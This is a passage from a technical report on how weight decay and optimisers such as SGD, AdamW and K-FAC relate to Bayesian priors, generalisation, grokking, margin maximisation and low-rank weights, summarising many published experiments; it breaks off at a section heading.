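Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem with a different prior, which gives first-layer weights a small variance along directions where the training inputs hardly vary. On digits with added Gaussian noise, this raised the accuracy of an averaged convolutional network from 32.7% to 58.3%. So the problem comes partly from the independent Gaussian prior, under which a pixel is likely to affect the network's output even if it was black in every training image.

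In this case the L2 penalty favours simpler functions than the posterior does, in that they depend on fewer inputs. Weight decay is not essential for this benefit, because without it the unused weights stay at their starting values, which are usually small. SGD without a penalty was about as robust to corrupted digits as SGD with one, but larger starting weights made it less robust to most corruptions.

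Averaging can also be safer. In another test, ten pixels indicated the correct label in the training images but not in the test images. A convolutional network with MAP weights got 48.6% of the test images right, compared with 64.3% for the posterior average.

### Does SGD draw from the posterior?

Some researchers have proposed that SGD behaves like a posterior sampler. Gradient descent with the right amount of added Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all directions samples from the posterior if it runs long enough. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would do the same if the noise from its random batches had these properties. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to set a constant step size so that the weights SGD visits around an optimum are distributed approximately according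 to the posterior there.

Ordinary training meets neither condition, because its noise is uneven and it stops long before it could explore the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, analyse what goes wrong when the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss is ½w₁² + 2w₂² and the starting weights come from a standard Gaussian, which also serves as the prior. The posterior standard deviations are 0.71 for w₁ and 0.45 for w₂. Gradient descent with tiny steps multiplies w₁ by e^(−t) and w₂ by e^(−4t) after time t. At t = 3, the spread of w₁ is about 8,000 times that of w₂, compared with 1.6 times in the posterior.

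The weights that SGD finds are therefore not posterior draws, but the functions it finds might still appear about as often as they do under the posterior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped as soon as it made no training errors. They repeated this from a million random starting points. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of 100 test images. To estimate the Bayesian frequencies, they took a million draws from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process.

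There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, yet the 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. For the most common functions, the SGD and Bayesian frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the Gaussian process. The researchers found similar agreement with other optimisers, and on film reviews and pictures of clothing.

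Some of this agreement may reflect how easy the tasks are. In these experiments, errors on different test images were roughly independent, and some images were much more likely to be misclassified than others. So two methods that misclassify the same few images at similar rates will produce the same functions with similar frequencies.

The agreement largely disappeared when the researchers made the task harder by randomising 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The test error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues explain that differences in volume between functions are much smaller with corrupted labels, so other influences on training matter more. Even with correct labels, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 with the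 optimiser Adam increased the error from 1.1% to 2.7%, although the posterior doesn't depend on batch size.

The Gaussian process also has a fixed kernel, and the researchers used wide layers to keep the networks close to that process. When a network solves a task by learning new features in its hidden layers, its kernel changes during training. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how SGD compares with the posterior of such networks.

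It also does not test weight decay, because the training procedure has no L2 penalty and the weight prior enters only as the distribution of starting weights. This matters because weight decay moves SGD away from posterior sampling for weights that the data do not determine. For example, SGD without decay leaves the weight of the pixel that is always black at its random starting value, which is exactly what a posterior draw would contain. Adding weight decay shrinks that weight to zero, its MAP value.

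This difference shows up in the labels when noise is added to the test digits, but not on ordinary digits, because the pixel is normally black there too. When Izmailov and colleagues added strong noise to MNIST digits, an SGD network classified almost 60% correctly, compared with about 20% for a single HMC draw.

### Guessing weights at random

One can also draw random weights until a network fits the training data, without using gradient descent. Each network that fits is an exact draw from the posterior in which all perfect fits have the same likelihood. Scherlis and Belrose report that Chiang and colleagues tried this "Guess & Check" method and other simple methods that use no gradients. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This suggests that gradient descent isn't necessary for generalisation, at least on problems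 small enough for guessing to succeed.

Finding a trained network's behaviour by guessing weights at random is impractical for realistic networks. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. That is about 12 decimal digits for each of the model's 31 million weights.

The idea that volume explains generalisation concerns the relative probabilities of networks that fit the data, so a tiny probability is not evidence against it. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and a "poisoned" copy that also learned to give wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse. Random weights were also less likely to land near it, as the idea predicts.

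The estimate combines norm and volume. If A is a region of weights that behave alike, the cost of describing it under a Gaussian prior, in units of natural logarithms, is

(average of ‖w‖² over A)/(2σ²) − log(volume of A) + constant

The L2 penalty corresponds to the first term only.

These estimates are rough. The method measures how far one can move from the trained weights in random directions before the network's behaviour changes, then raises each distance to the power of the number of weights. The few directions with unusually long distances dominate the result, and random sampling almost always misses them, so the simplest version's estimate can be too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling flatter directions more often raises the estimate, but nobody knows how close this brings it to the true value.

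Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They favour the weaker claim that training ends in each separate low-loss region with a probability roughly proportional to that region's prior probability. Their results are consistent with this, but testing it directly would require measuring how often training ends in each region.

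## What weight decay does inside real optimisers

Weight decay finds the MAP estimate only if training minimises the loss plus the L2 penalty. Plain SGD follows an estimate of the gradient of that sum, but most large networks train with Adam or AdamW and contain normalisation layers. These optimisers and layers both change the effect of weight decay.

To compare optimisers, define the decay coefficient κ so that each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηκ. Under plain SGD, κ = 2λ.

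### Adam and AdamW

Adding the penalty (κ/2)‖w‖² to the loss adds κw to its gradient, which under plain SGD has the same effect as decay. Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. It keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/√v

Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If the loss includes the penalty, then g = ∇L + κw, and Adam divides the penalty's pull by √v as well. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed leaving the penalty out of g and shrinking the weights directly. In its usual form, their optimiser AdamW takes the step

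w ← (1 − ηκ)w − ηm/√v

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and their gradients have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. With a small L2 penalty in the loss, Adam pulls the second weight towards zero 100 times as fast as the first. AdamW, which uses decoupled decay, shrinks both at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 penalty reproduces decoupled decay when the optimiser scales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. In their image classification experiments, AdamW had about 15% lower test error, in relative terms, than Adam with an L2 penalty.

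So what does AdamW minimise? If the divisors √v were fixed numbers sᵢ, it would come to rest where ∂L/∂wᵢ = −κsᵢwᵢ, which is the condition for a minimum of

L(w) + (κ/2) Σ sᵢwᵢ²

This looks like a Gaussian prior that is narrower for weights with larger gradients. But the gradients depend on the data, so nobody could have written this prior down before seeing the data.

In practice the divisors change during training. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, analysed the case where every step uses the whole training set. As the weights settle, √v approaches the size of the gradient, so m/√v approaches 1 or −1 wherever the gradient isn't zero. A weight can then rest in only two situations: its gradient is zero, or the decay κw exactly balances a step of size 1, which happens at w = ±1/κ. They proved that if AdamW converges, with β₁ ≤ β₂ and a step size that doesn't shrink too quickly,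 it reaches a KKT point of the problem

minimise L(w), with every weight between −1/κ and 1/κ

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. The corresponding prior is uniform inside a box, with no preference for small weights. For the one-weight loss (w − 3)², the end points are:

| κ | SGD with decay | AdamW on the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 3 |
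| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2 |

SGD shrinks the weight a little in both cases, while AdamW does not shrink it until it reaches the edge of the box. With small random batches, √v mostly measures noise and stays large even when the average gradient is near zero, so the weighted penalty probably describes ordinary training better.

Decoupled decay can still be given a Bayesian interpretation. Loshchilov and Hutter summarise a theory by Laurence Aitchison in which the best value of each weight moves as the other weights change, and the optimiser tracks it. Decay then corresponds to assuming that this best value drifts towards zero between steps. This assumption is about the course of training rather than which functions are likely.

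### Normalisation removes the minimum

Batch normalisation takes a unit's weighted sum z = w·x, subtracts the mean of z over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying w by a positive number α multiplies z, its mean and its standard deviation by α, and the α cancels:

(αz − α·mean)/(α·sd) = (z − mean)/sd

The function is therefore the same for w and αw. The same holds for layer normalisation if α multiplies the layer's whole weight matrix. The penalised loss becomes

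L(αw) + (κ/2)‖αw‖² = L(w) + (κ/2)α²‖w‖²

We can bring the penalty as close to zero as we like, without changing the function, by making α small enough. Every function these weights can compute therefore has a representation cost of zero in the limit, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them. No weights reach that limit, because at w = 0 the normalisation divides zero by zero. In practice, software adds a tiny constant to the divisor, so the invariance breaks down once the weights are extremely small. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that the penalty does not make the function simpler.

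The width σ of a Gaussian prior on these weights doesn't matter either. In a bias-free ReLU classifier without normalisation, σ affects the likelihood but not the prior over labels. With normalisation it affects neither, so the posterior over functions is the same for every σ. The L2 penalty keeps its usual meaning only for weights that aren't followed by normalisation, such as those of the last layer.

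### The effective learning rate

Weight decay does still affect normalised networks, because the length of w determines how fast its direction changes. Let r be the length and u = w/r the direction. Differentiating L(αw) = L(w) gives

∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α

so halving the weights doubles the gradient. Writing G for the size of the gradient at u, one step moves the weights by ηG/r, which turns them through an angle of about ηG/r². This is what would happen to weights of length 1 with a step size of η/r², called the effective learning rate.

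Moving along w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step then makes w longer, while decay makes it shorter:

r² ← (1 − ηκ)²r² + η²G²/r²

For small ηκ, the two effects balance when r⁴ = ηG²/(2κ). The angle per step is then

ηG/r² = √(2ηκ)

With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, at every step. Quadrupling κ doubles the angle. Without decay, r keeps growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. Stronger decay therefore makes these weights learn faster.

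To check this, van Laarhoven trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and rescaled the weights to length 1 after each step. Changing the L2 penalty then had almost no effect on test error, except when the penalty was very high.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this even more directly in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018). Decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer ResNet trained with SGD from 73.6% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Nearly all of the benefit came from decaying the layers with batch normalisation, and decaying the last layer made little difference. The researchers then trained a network without decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled each normalised layer's weights to the length they had in the run with decay. This rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, yet it closed almost the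 whole gap in accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a higher effective learning rate helps by increasing the gradient noise.

They also found a case where decay does restrain the function. K-FAC is an optimiser that multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse of a curvature matrix C, and decoupled decay then acts roughly like the penalty wᵀCw. For one choice of C and a linear network, this penalty measures how much the outputs change with the inputs, so it favours flatter functions. In a 32-layer ResNet without batch normalisation, decay with this version of K-FAC raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.2% to 90.6%. With SGD, decay raised it only from 85.5% to 86.6%.

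Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the balance argument to AdamW and other optimisers. They modelled the weights as a random walk driven by gradient noise, and report that the resulting formulas predict real training well. Under AdamW, all layers turn at the same rate because the angle per step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Using Adam with an L2 penalty instead makes the angle depend on gradient size, so some layers turn faster than others. They found that this difference contributes to AdamW's advantage.

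Their formulas also give the typical size of a single weight under AdamW, √(η/(2κ)). This is 0.055 for η = 0.0006 and κ = 0.1, values from the language model experiments described below. The box in Xie and Li's theorem extends to ±10, so it does not affect weights of this size.

### Equal penalised loss, different test error

Zhang and colleagues' main explanation relies on exact scale invariance, which many networks lack. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, looked for an explanation that doesn't rely on it. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the same decay but different step sizes, and later lowered the step size to the same small value in every run. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss. Their test errors still differed, and only the runs that began with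 large steps reached the lowest error. The penalised loss, which the MAP estimate minimises, therefore can't explain which of these networks generalise better.

Their explanation is that decay keeps SGD noisy. Once a classifier labels its training images correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy further just by enlarging its weights. The loss approaches zero, and the gradients and their noise vanish with it. Decay stops the growth, so the loss stays above zero and the noise persists. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the noisy weights then settle, on average, near a stationary point of

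L(w) + (κ/2)‖w‖² + ηs²‖J‖²

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and s is the size of the noise, which itself depends on η and κ.

An 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, behaved as the conjecture predicts. Runs with the same product ηκ had similar test errors and similar ‖J‖. As the product increased, ‖J‖ fell steadily, but test error was lowest near ηκ = 0.005 and then rose.

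The extra term resembles the correction that Qiu and colleagues used to search for the most probable function. Both penalise weights at which small changes would alter the outputs a lot, but the extra term sums squared derivatives, whereas the correction takes the logarithm of a determinant. The conjecture is unproven, but if it is roughly right, SGD with decay moves away from the MAP weights and towards the most probable function, which Wolpert argued was the better target.

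### Language models

Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so they can memorise little of it. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss, whereas a prior that pulls a model away from the best fit would normally raise it.

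They explained the improvement with the effective learning rate, which for Adam-like optimisers is η/‖w‖. They trained a model without decay but adjusted its step size so that η/‖w‖ followed the same path as in a run with decay. With 32-bit numbers, the two loss curves matched throughout training. For this model, then, decay had the same effect on the loss as a different schedule of step sizes.

Decay also kept training from breaking down in the less precise bfloat16 format. At a step size of 0.001 and a context of 1,024 tokens, all the runs without decay broke down late in training. Using 32-bit numbers or a smaller step size also prevented this, though smaller steps made training slower.

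They write in their abstract that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they write "seldom". "Seldom" is the safer claim, since they tested only a few image classifiers and one small language model.

Later work on language models has mostly supported the effective learning rate explanation. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares weight decay with training that holds the length of each block of weights fixed. When the step size followed a cosine curve down towards zero, training with fixed lengths had a higher loss than training with decay at first, but a lower loss by the end. When the step size stayed constant for most of training and fell only at the end, training with fixed lengths had a higher loss throughout. The loss depended on how the effective learning rate changed over the whole of training.

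The balance formula, r⁴ = ηG²/(2κ), also predicts that if η falls during training while κ stays the same, the equilibrium length r shrinks and the gradients grow. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), Defazio traced a rise in the ratio of gradient to weights late in training to this interaction, and proposed lowering κ in proportion to η, which keeps r constant in the formula.

Very small weights can also make training unstable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that stronger decay led to more frequent loss spikes in transformers with each of five normalisation schemes, although none of these networks is exactly scale-invariant.

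### Slow drift towards smaller weights

In networks without normalisation, decay can still reduce the norm in a way that changes the function. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes how this happens under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, when κ is very small. Time is measured as step size multiplied by the number of steps. At first the decay is too weak to matter, and the weights follow the path they would take without it until they fit the data. The gradient of the loss is then almost zero, so even a weak decay can move the weights. Over a time of order 1/κ, they drift noticeably along the set of solutions, always in the direction that reduces the norm fastest without leaving the set.

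The two thermometers from the start of the report show the drift in its simplest form. If their readings always agree in training, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data, so starting weights of 501 and −499 already fit it. Decay then shrinks the difference between the weights from 1,000 as 1000e^(−κt), while the loss keeps their sum near 2. With κ = 0.001, the difference reaches 1 at about t = 6,900. The weights end up near 1 and 1, which compute a different function from the starting weights.

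The drift can also leave the function unchanged. Suppose the output is w₁w₂, the target is 6 and the weights start at (1, 5). Gradient flow without decay keeps w₂² − w₁² at its initial value of 24, so the first phase ends with a squared norm of 26.8. Decay then shrinks that difference as 24e^(−2κt) while the output stays at about 6, and the squared norm falls towards 12, the smallest squared norm that gives an output of 6.

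The theorem holds in the limit as κ goes to zero, under these assumptions:

- the loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks
- without decay, the weights stay bounded, which excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly under cross-entropy
- the solutions near the end of the first phase form a smooth surface of local minima, and the loss curves upwards at more than some minimum rate in every direction off the surface

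Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the weights end up close to KKT points, where no small move along the surface reduces the norm to first order. Such a point need not be the solution with the smallest norm, so it need not be the MAP estimate. Boursier and colleagues also stress that their result is about optimisation, makes no statistical assumptions and does not guarantee lower test error.

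Test error did improve in their examples. They filled in the missing half of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 by writing it as a product of two matrices. An L2 penalty on those two matrices favours a product of low rank. The training loss fell to nearly zero almost at once, but the test loss stayed high. Much later, all but three of the product's singular values shrank towards zero, and the product matched the true matrix. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and the next section covers experiments on it.

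Whether a run lasts long enough for the drift depends on both η and κ, because a time of 1/κ takes 1/(ηκ) steps. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.0005, that is 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images.

### Classification and large margins

The theorem excludes classifiers that fit their data perfectly because, without a penalty, their loss has no minimum at finite weights for the optimiser to drift along. With labels y of 1 or −1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y f_w(x))), which keeps falling as y f_w(x) grows. Multiplying the weights of a bias-free ReLU network with L layers by c multiplies its output by cᴸ, so once every label is right, scaling the weights up always reduces the loss.

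A small penalty creates one, and it selects a particular kind of function. Define the normalised margin γ as the smallest value of y f(x) over the training examples after rescaling the weights to length 1. When the weights have a large norm r, the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss, and the objective is roughly

exp(−γrᴸ) + λr²

A network with a larger normalised margin γ reaches the same loss with a smaller weight norm. For two layers and λ = 0.0001, the minimum of the loss plus the weight penalty is 0.0079 when γ = 0.1 and 0.0043 when γ = 0.2. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Regularization Matters* that as λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimum approaches the largest one the architecture can achieve. Equivalently, in this limit the network computes a function with the smallest representation cost among those for which y f(x) is at least 1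 on every training example.

They also constructed a task on which this preference helps. Only two of d inputs determine the label, and the others are random. The global minimum of the penalised loss generalises from a number of examples proportional to d, while a kernel method that corresponds to a very wide network whose hidden features barely change needs about d². Ignoring constants, with 1,000 inputs the first needs a thousand examples and the kernel method needs a million.

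A similar preference appears without any penalty. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. This happens because the gradient weights each example by about exp(−y f(x)). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the first gets about 2.7 times as much weight. Once the network's weights have grown enough to make these margins 10 and 20, it gets about 22,000 times as much, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the example with the smallest margin.

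The result covers ReLU networks without biases under gradient flow, and smooth homogeneous networks under gradient descent. It guarantees only that the direction of the weights approaches KKT points of the margin problem, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent misses the largest margin. Wei and colleagues' theorem is stronger in this respect, but it describes the global minimum, not what training finds in an ordinary network.

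Without a penalty, the process is also extremely slow. The weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/L), so a two-layer network's norm at t = 1,000 doesn't double until about t = 10¹². A penalty can make a visible difference much sooner. Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network from large starting weights on 200 examples for 20,000 steps. The network had a larger margin and better test accuracy with λ = 0.0005 than without a penalty.

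Neither margin theorem accounts for the gains that D'Angelo and colleagues found in image classifiers. The theorems describe training as the loss goes to zero, but those gains came from weight decay strong enough to keep the loss from approaching zero.

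## Whether weight decay makes trained networks simpler

Testing whether weight decay makes networks simpler requires varying the decay and measuring the complexity of the function each network learns. Most experiments measure only accuracy on new data, which decay can also improve by raising the effective learning rate.

A well-known early experiment suggested that weight decay at its usual strength matters little. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It fitted all the labels, even with weight decay. When trained on the correct labels without data augmentation, it classified 86.0% of new images correctly with decay and 85.8% without it. So decay doesn't stop a network from memorising, and a network can generalise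 without it. But no simple function fits random labels, so the experiment can't show which function decay favours when a simple one and a complicated one both fit.

### Grokking

Tables of arithmetic allow a better test, because a network can either memorise the entries or learn the rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on part of such a table and tested it on the rest. One table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about order or size. When trained on half of this table, the network fitted those entries in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get nearly all the others right. The researchers named this delayed generalisation grokking.

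That run used no weight decay. On another table, the products of the 120 permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of training entries the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. Decaying the weights towards their random starting values instead of zero worked nearly as well. In Bayesian terms, this method corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on a random network. Power and colleagues concluded that a prior favouring small weights explains only part of the benefit of weight decay.

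Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer learns when it groks addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, using AdamW with a step size η of 0.001 and a decay coefficient κ of 1. The network learned to add numbers as rotations:

- It turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b into cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), where ω is a whole multiple of 2π/113.
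- It combines these into cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), using the standard trigonometric identities.
- It gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

With a single frequency ω, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network adds the scores for five frequencies, so a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores lower at others. When the researchers deleted everything except these five frequencies from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%.

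The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. The rotation circuit then formed gradually, while the test loss stayed high. The memorised answers faded and the test loss dropped only after about 9,400 passes. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed and sharply while the memorised answers faded. Without decay or another regulariser, the circuit did not form. Stronger decay made grokking faster, as *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) also found on a synthetic reasoning task.

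Whether the network became simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. It did by description length, since addition modulo 113 has a very short program, while a plain list of the roughly 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits. But changing either input always changes the answer, as with parity, so no function of two inputs is more complex as measured by sensitivity to the input.

Weight decay can also make a network's weights simpler without making its function simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the networks still grokked. When dropout switched off half of the units at a time, the networks gave the correct sum for more than 99.95% of pairs, as did those trained with decay, but they used many more frequencies in their first layer. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong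 and close to 1 when a few dominate, was 0.20 to 0.26 for these networks and 0.55 to 0.80 for the ones trained with decay.

### Why the rule can need less norm than the table

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation of why decay favours the rule. Larger outputs for the correct answers lower the cross-entropy, but they require larger weights, which decay penalises. If one circuit implements the rule and another memorises the table, the penalised loss is lower when the outputs come from the circuit that can produce them with a smaller weight norm. Grokking occurs if that circuit is the one implementing the rule and the network learns it more slowly than the memorising circuit.

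We can see how this works by supposing that the circuits use separate weights and have L layers without biases. Let C_rule and C_table be the squared norms with which they produce outputs of size 1 on the training data. Scaling the outputs to a and b gives a total squared norm of

a^(2/L) C_rule + b^(2/L) C_table

The training loss depends only on a + b. Suppose a + b = 1 and the table needs twice the squared weight norm that the rule needs to produce the same output. With one layer, the norm is smallest at a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, so the network keeps some memorisation. With two or more layers, it is smallest at a = 1 and b = 0. Varma and colleagues found both outcomes in their own simplified model.

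Their theory also predicts that the weight norm needed to memorise, for a given output size, grows with each new example, while the norm needed to use the rule stays the same. They tested this on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed a larger norm for the same output size as the dataset grew, but networks that had learned the rule did not. Results varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some that used the rule.

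The theory therefore implies a critical dataset size, below which memorising incurs a smaller weight penalty than generalising. Varma and colleagues took networks that already added perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the addition table. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. This happened at the same dataset size for every decay strength they tried. The theory predicts this because stronger decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

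Ungrokking is the clearest evidence that decay favours a small norm rather than the rule itself. Networks that had already learned modular addition switched to memorisation after further training with decay. Memorisation can still count as simpler by description length, since a short enough list of answers takes fewer bits than any rule.

Near the critical training-set size, networks can end up generalising only partially. This happened in at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, and one of those six reached a test accuracy of 83%.

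### Grokking without decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory relies on decay and that networks sometimes grok without it, and they suggest that gradient descent has a similar preference of its own. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, with 90% of the pairs for training, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose, so a falling norm can't explain grokking in this case.

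Their explanation is that training starts out "lazy". If the network multiplies its output by a large constant α, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the hidden units hardly change. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed, random features, which can fit the training data but often generalises poorly. Later the features adapt to the task, and the test loss falls. Learning a quadratic function of D inputs takes about D² examples with fixed features but only about D with learned features, the same gap as in Wei and colleagues' classification task. Grokking can occur when the number of examples is between D and D².

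This also explains some of the earlier evidence about weight norm. *Omnigrok* (2022) had produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though more weakly than on arithmetic. Its method included large starting weights, which also make training lazy. Kumar and colleagues removed grokking on MNIST by reducing α without changing the starting weights, and did the same in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. They think weight decay may speed up grokking by pushing the network out of the lazy phase.

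Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay, which seems to contradict these results. The disagreement may arise from how closely the network fits the training data before it generalises. When training loss is exactly zero, only weight decay can move the weights. Kumar and colleagues' networks had low but nonzero training loss, so fitting the data still moved their weights.

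### Other penalties

Penalties other than L2 can also lead to grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with 40% of the pairs. It grokked with an L2, an L1 or a nuclear norm penalty. In each case, halving the product of step size and penalty strength roughly doubled the delay before generalisation. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm was a poor guide to generalisation because it rose while the network generalised.

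Nanda and colleagues had found no grokking with an L1 penalty and suggested that the penalty works against the rotation circuit, which spreads its computation over many units. Their networks were transformers, and their L1 penalties were very strong, with coefficients of 1, 10 and 100. The two results therefore don't settle whether L1 helps in general.

L2 can pick the wrong function. Suppose the true weights of a linear model are (1, 0) and the only observation is 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), while the one with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0), the true weights. Notsawo and colleagues ran a larger version with 30 observations and 100 weights, only five of them non-zero. With an L1 penalty, the model first fitted the observations and much later found the true weights. With an L2 penalty, it can't find them however long it trains. If the observations are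 random, the solution with the smallest L2 norm misses 70% of the squared length of the true weights on average.

When the L2 runs started from large weights, the error still dropped suddenly as the weight norm fell, but it levelled off far from zero. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". So a late, sharp drop in test error is not enough to show that weight decay has led to the right solution.

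This conflicts with a stronger claim in Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, that a falling L2 norm is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. Their argument rests on a bound for networks that fit the training data exactly:

average squared slope of the outputs with respect to the inputs ≤ (‖w‖²/smallest ‖x‖²) × sharpness

Sharpness is the total curvature of the loss. A smaller norm lowers the bound only if sharpness doesn't rise enough to offset this, and even a very smooth function can still make wrong predictions.

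Tan and Huang measured a property of the learned function, which few grokking studies do. On MNIST and modular addition, they added noise to the training inputs and recorded how much the outputs changed. The change became smaller after the network had fitted the training data, so by this measure the function became smoother. But weight norm and sharpness fell together, and Tan and Huang did not compare different amounts of decay in these measurements, so the results don't show that decay made the function smoother. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

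### Does decay lower the rank?

Rank is easier to measure than the complexity of a function, and there is stronger evidence that weight decay lowers rank. Notsawo and colleagues recovered a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 measurements with a nuclear norm penalty. Applying L2 decay directly to the entries fails here because it sets every unobserved entry to zero. If the model instead stores the matrix as a product of two others, as in a two-layer linear network, L2 decay favours low rank.

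Transformers contain such products. An attention layer multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix to determine which earlier tokens it uses, and a similar pair determines what information it passes on. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that decay significantly lowered the rank of both products, even when no training data was repeated. They also found that lower rank, though it makes the weights simpler, could worsen a language model's predictions, and that it helped to set the decay for attention layers separately from the rest.

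Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, studied single weight matrices instead of products. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank 1, so a batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B. After T steps, decay has multiplied the old weights by (1 − ηκ)^T. The weights are then mostly a sum of T recent gradients, and that sum has rank at most BT.

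This argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With η = 0.1, κ = 0.0005 and batches of 128, the old weights take about 92,000 steps to shrink to 1% of their original size. The argument then only limits the rank to at most 11.8 million, far more than any real layer allows. The experiments are more informative. Galanti and colleagues found lower rank with stronger decay, larger learning rates and smaller batches, but only a marginal effect on test performance.

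A low rank doesn't by itself show that weight decay caused it. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed gradient descent from very small starting weights, without decay. The direction in which the weights first grow fastest has nearly rank-1 matrices in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, that is a factor of 2 in layer 16. The proof covers only the start of training. They conjecture that the bottleneck rank then rises step by step until the network fits the data. If so, training would reach functions of low bottleneck rank first even without a penalty.

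### Language models with little data

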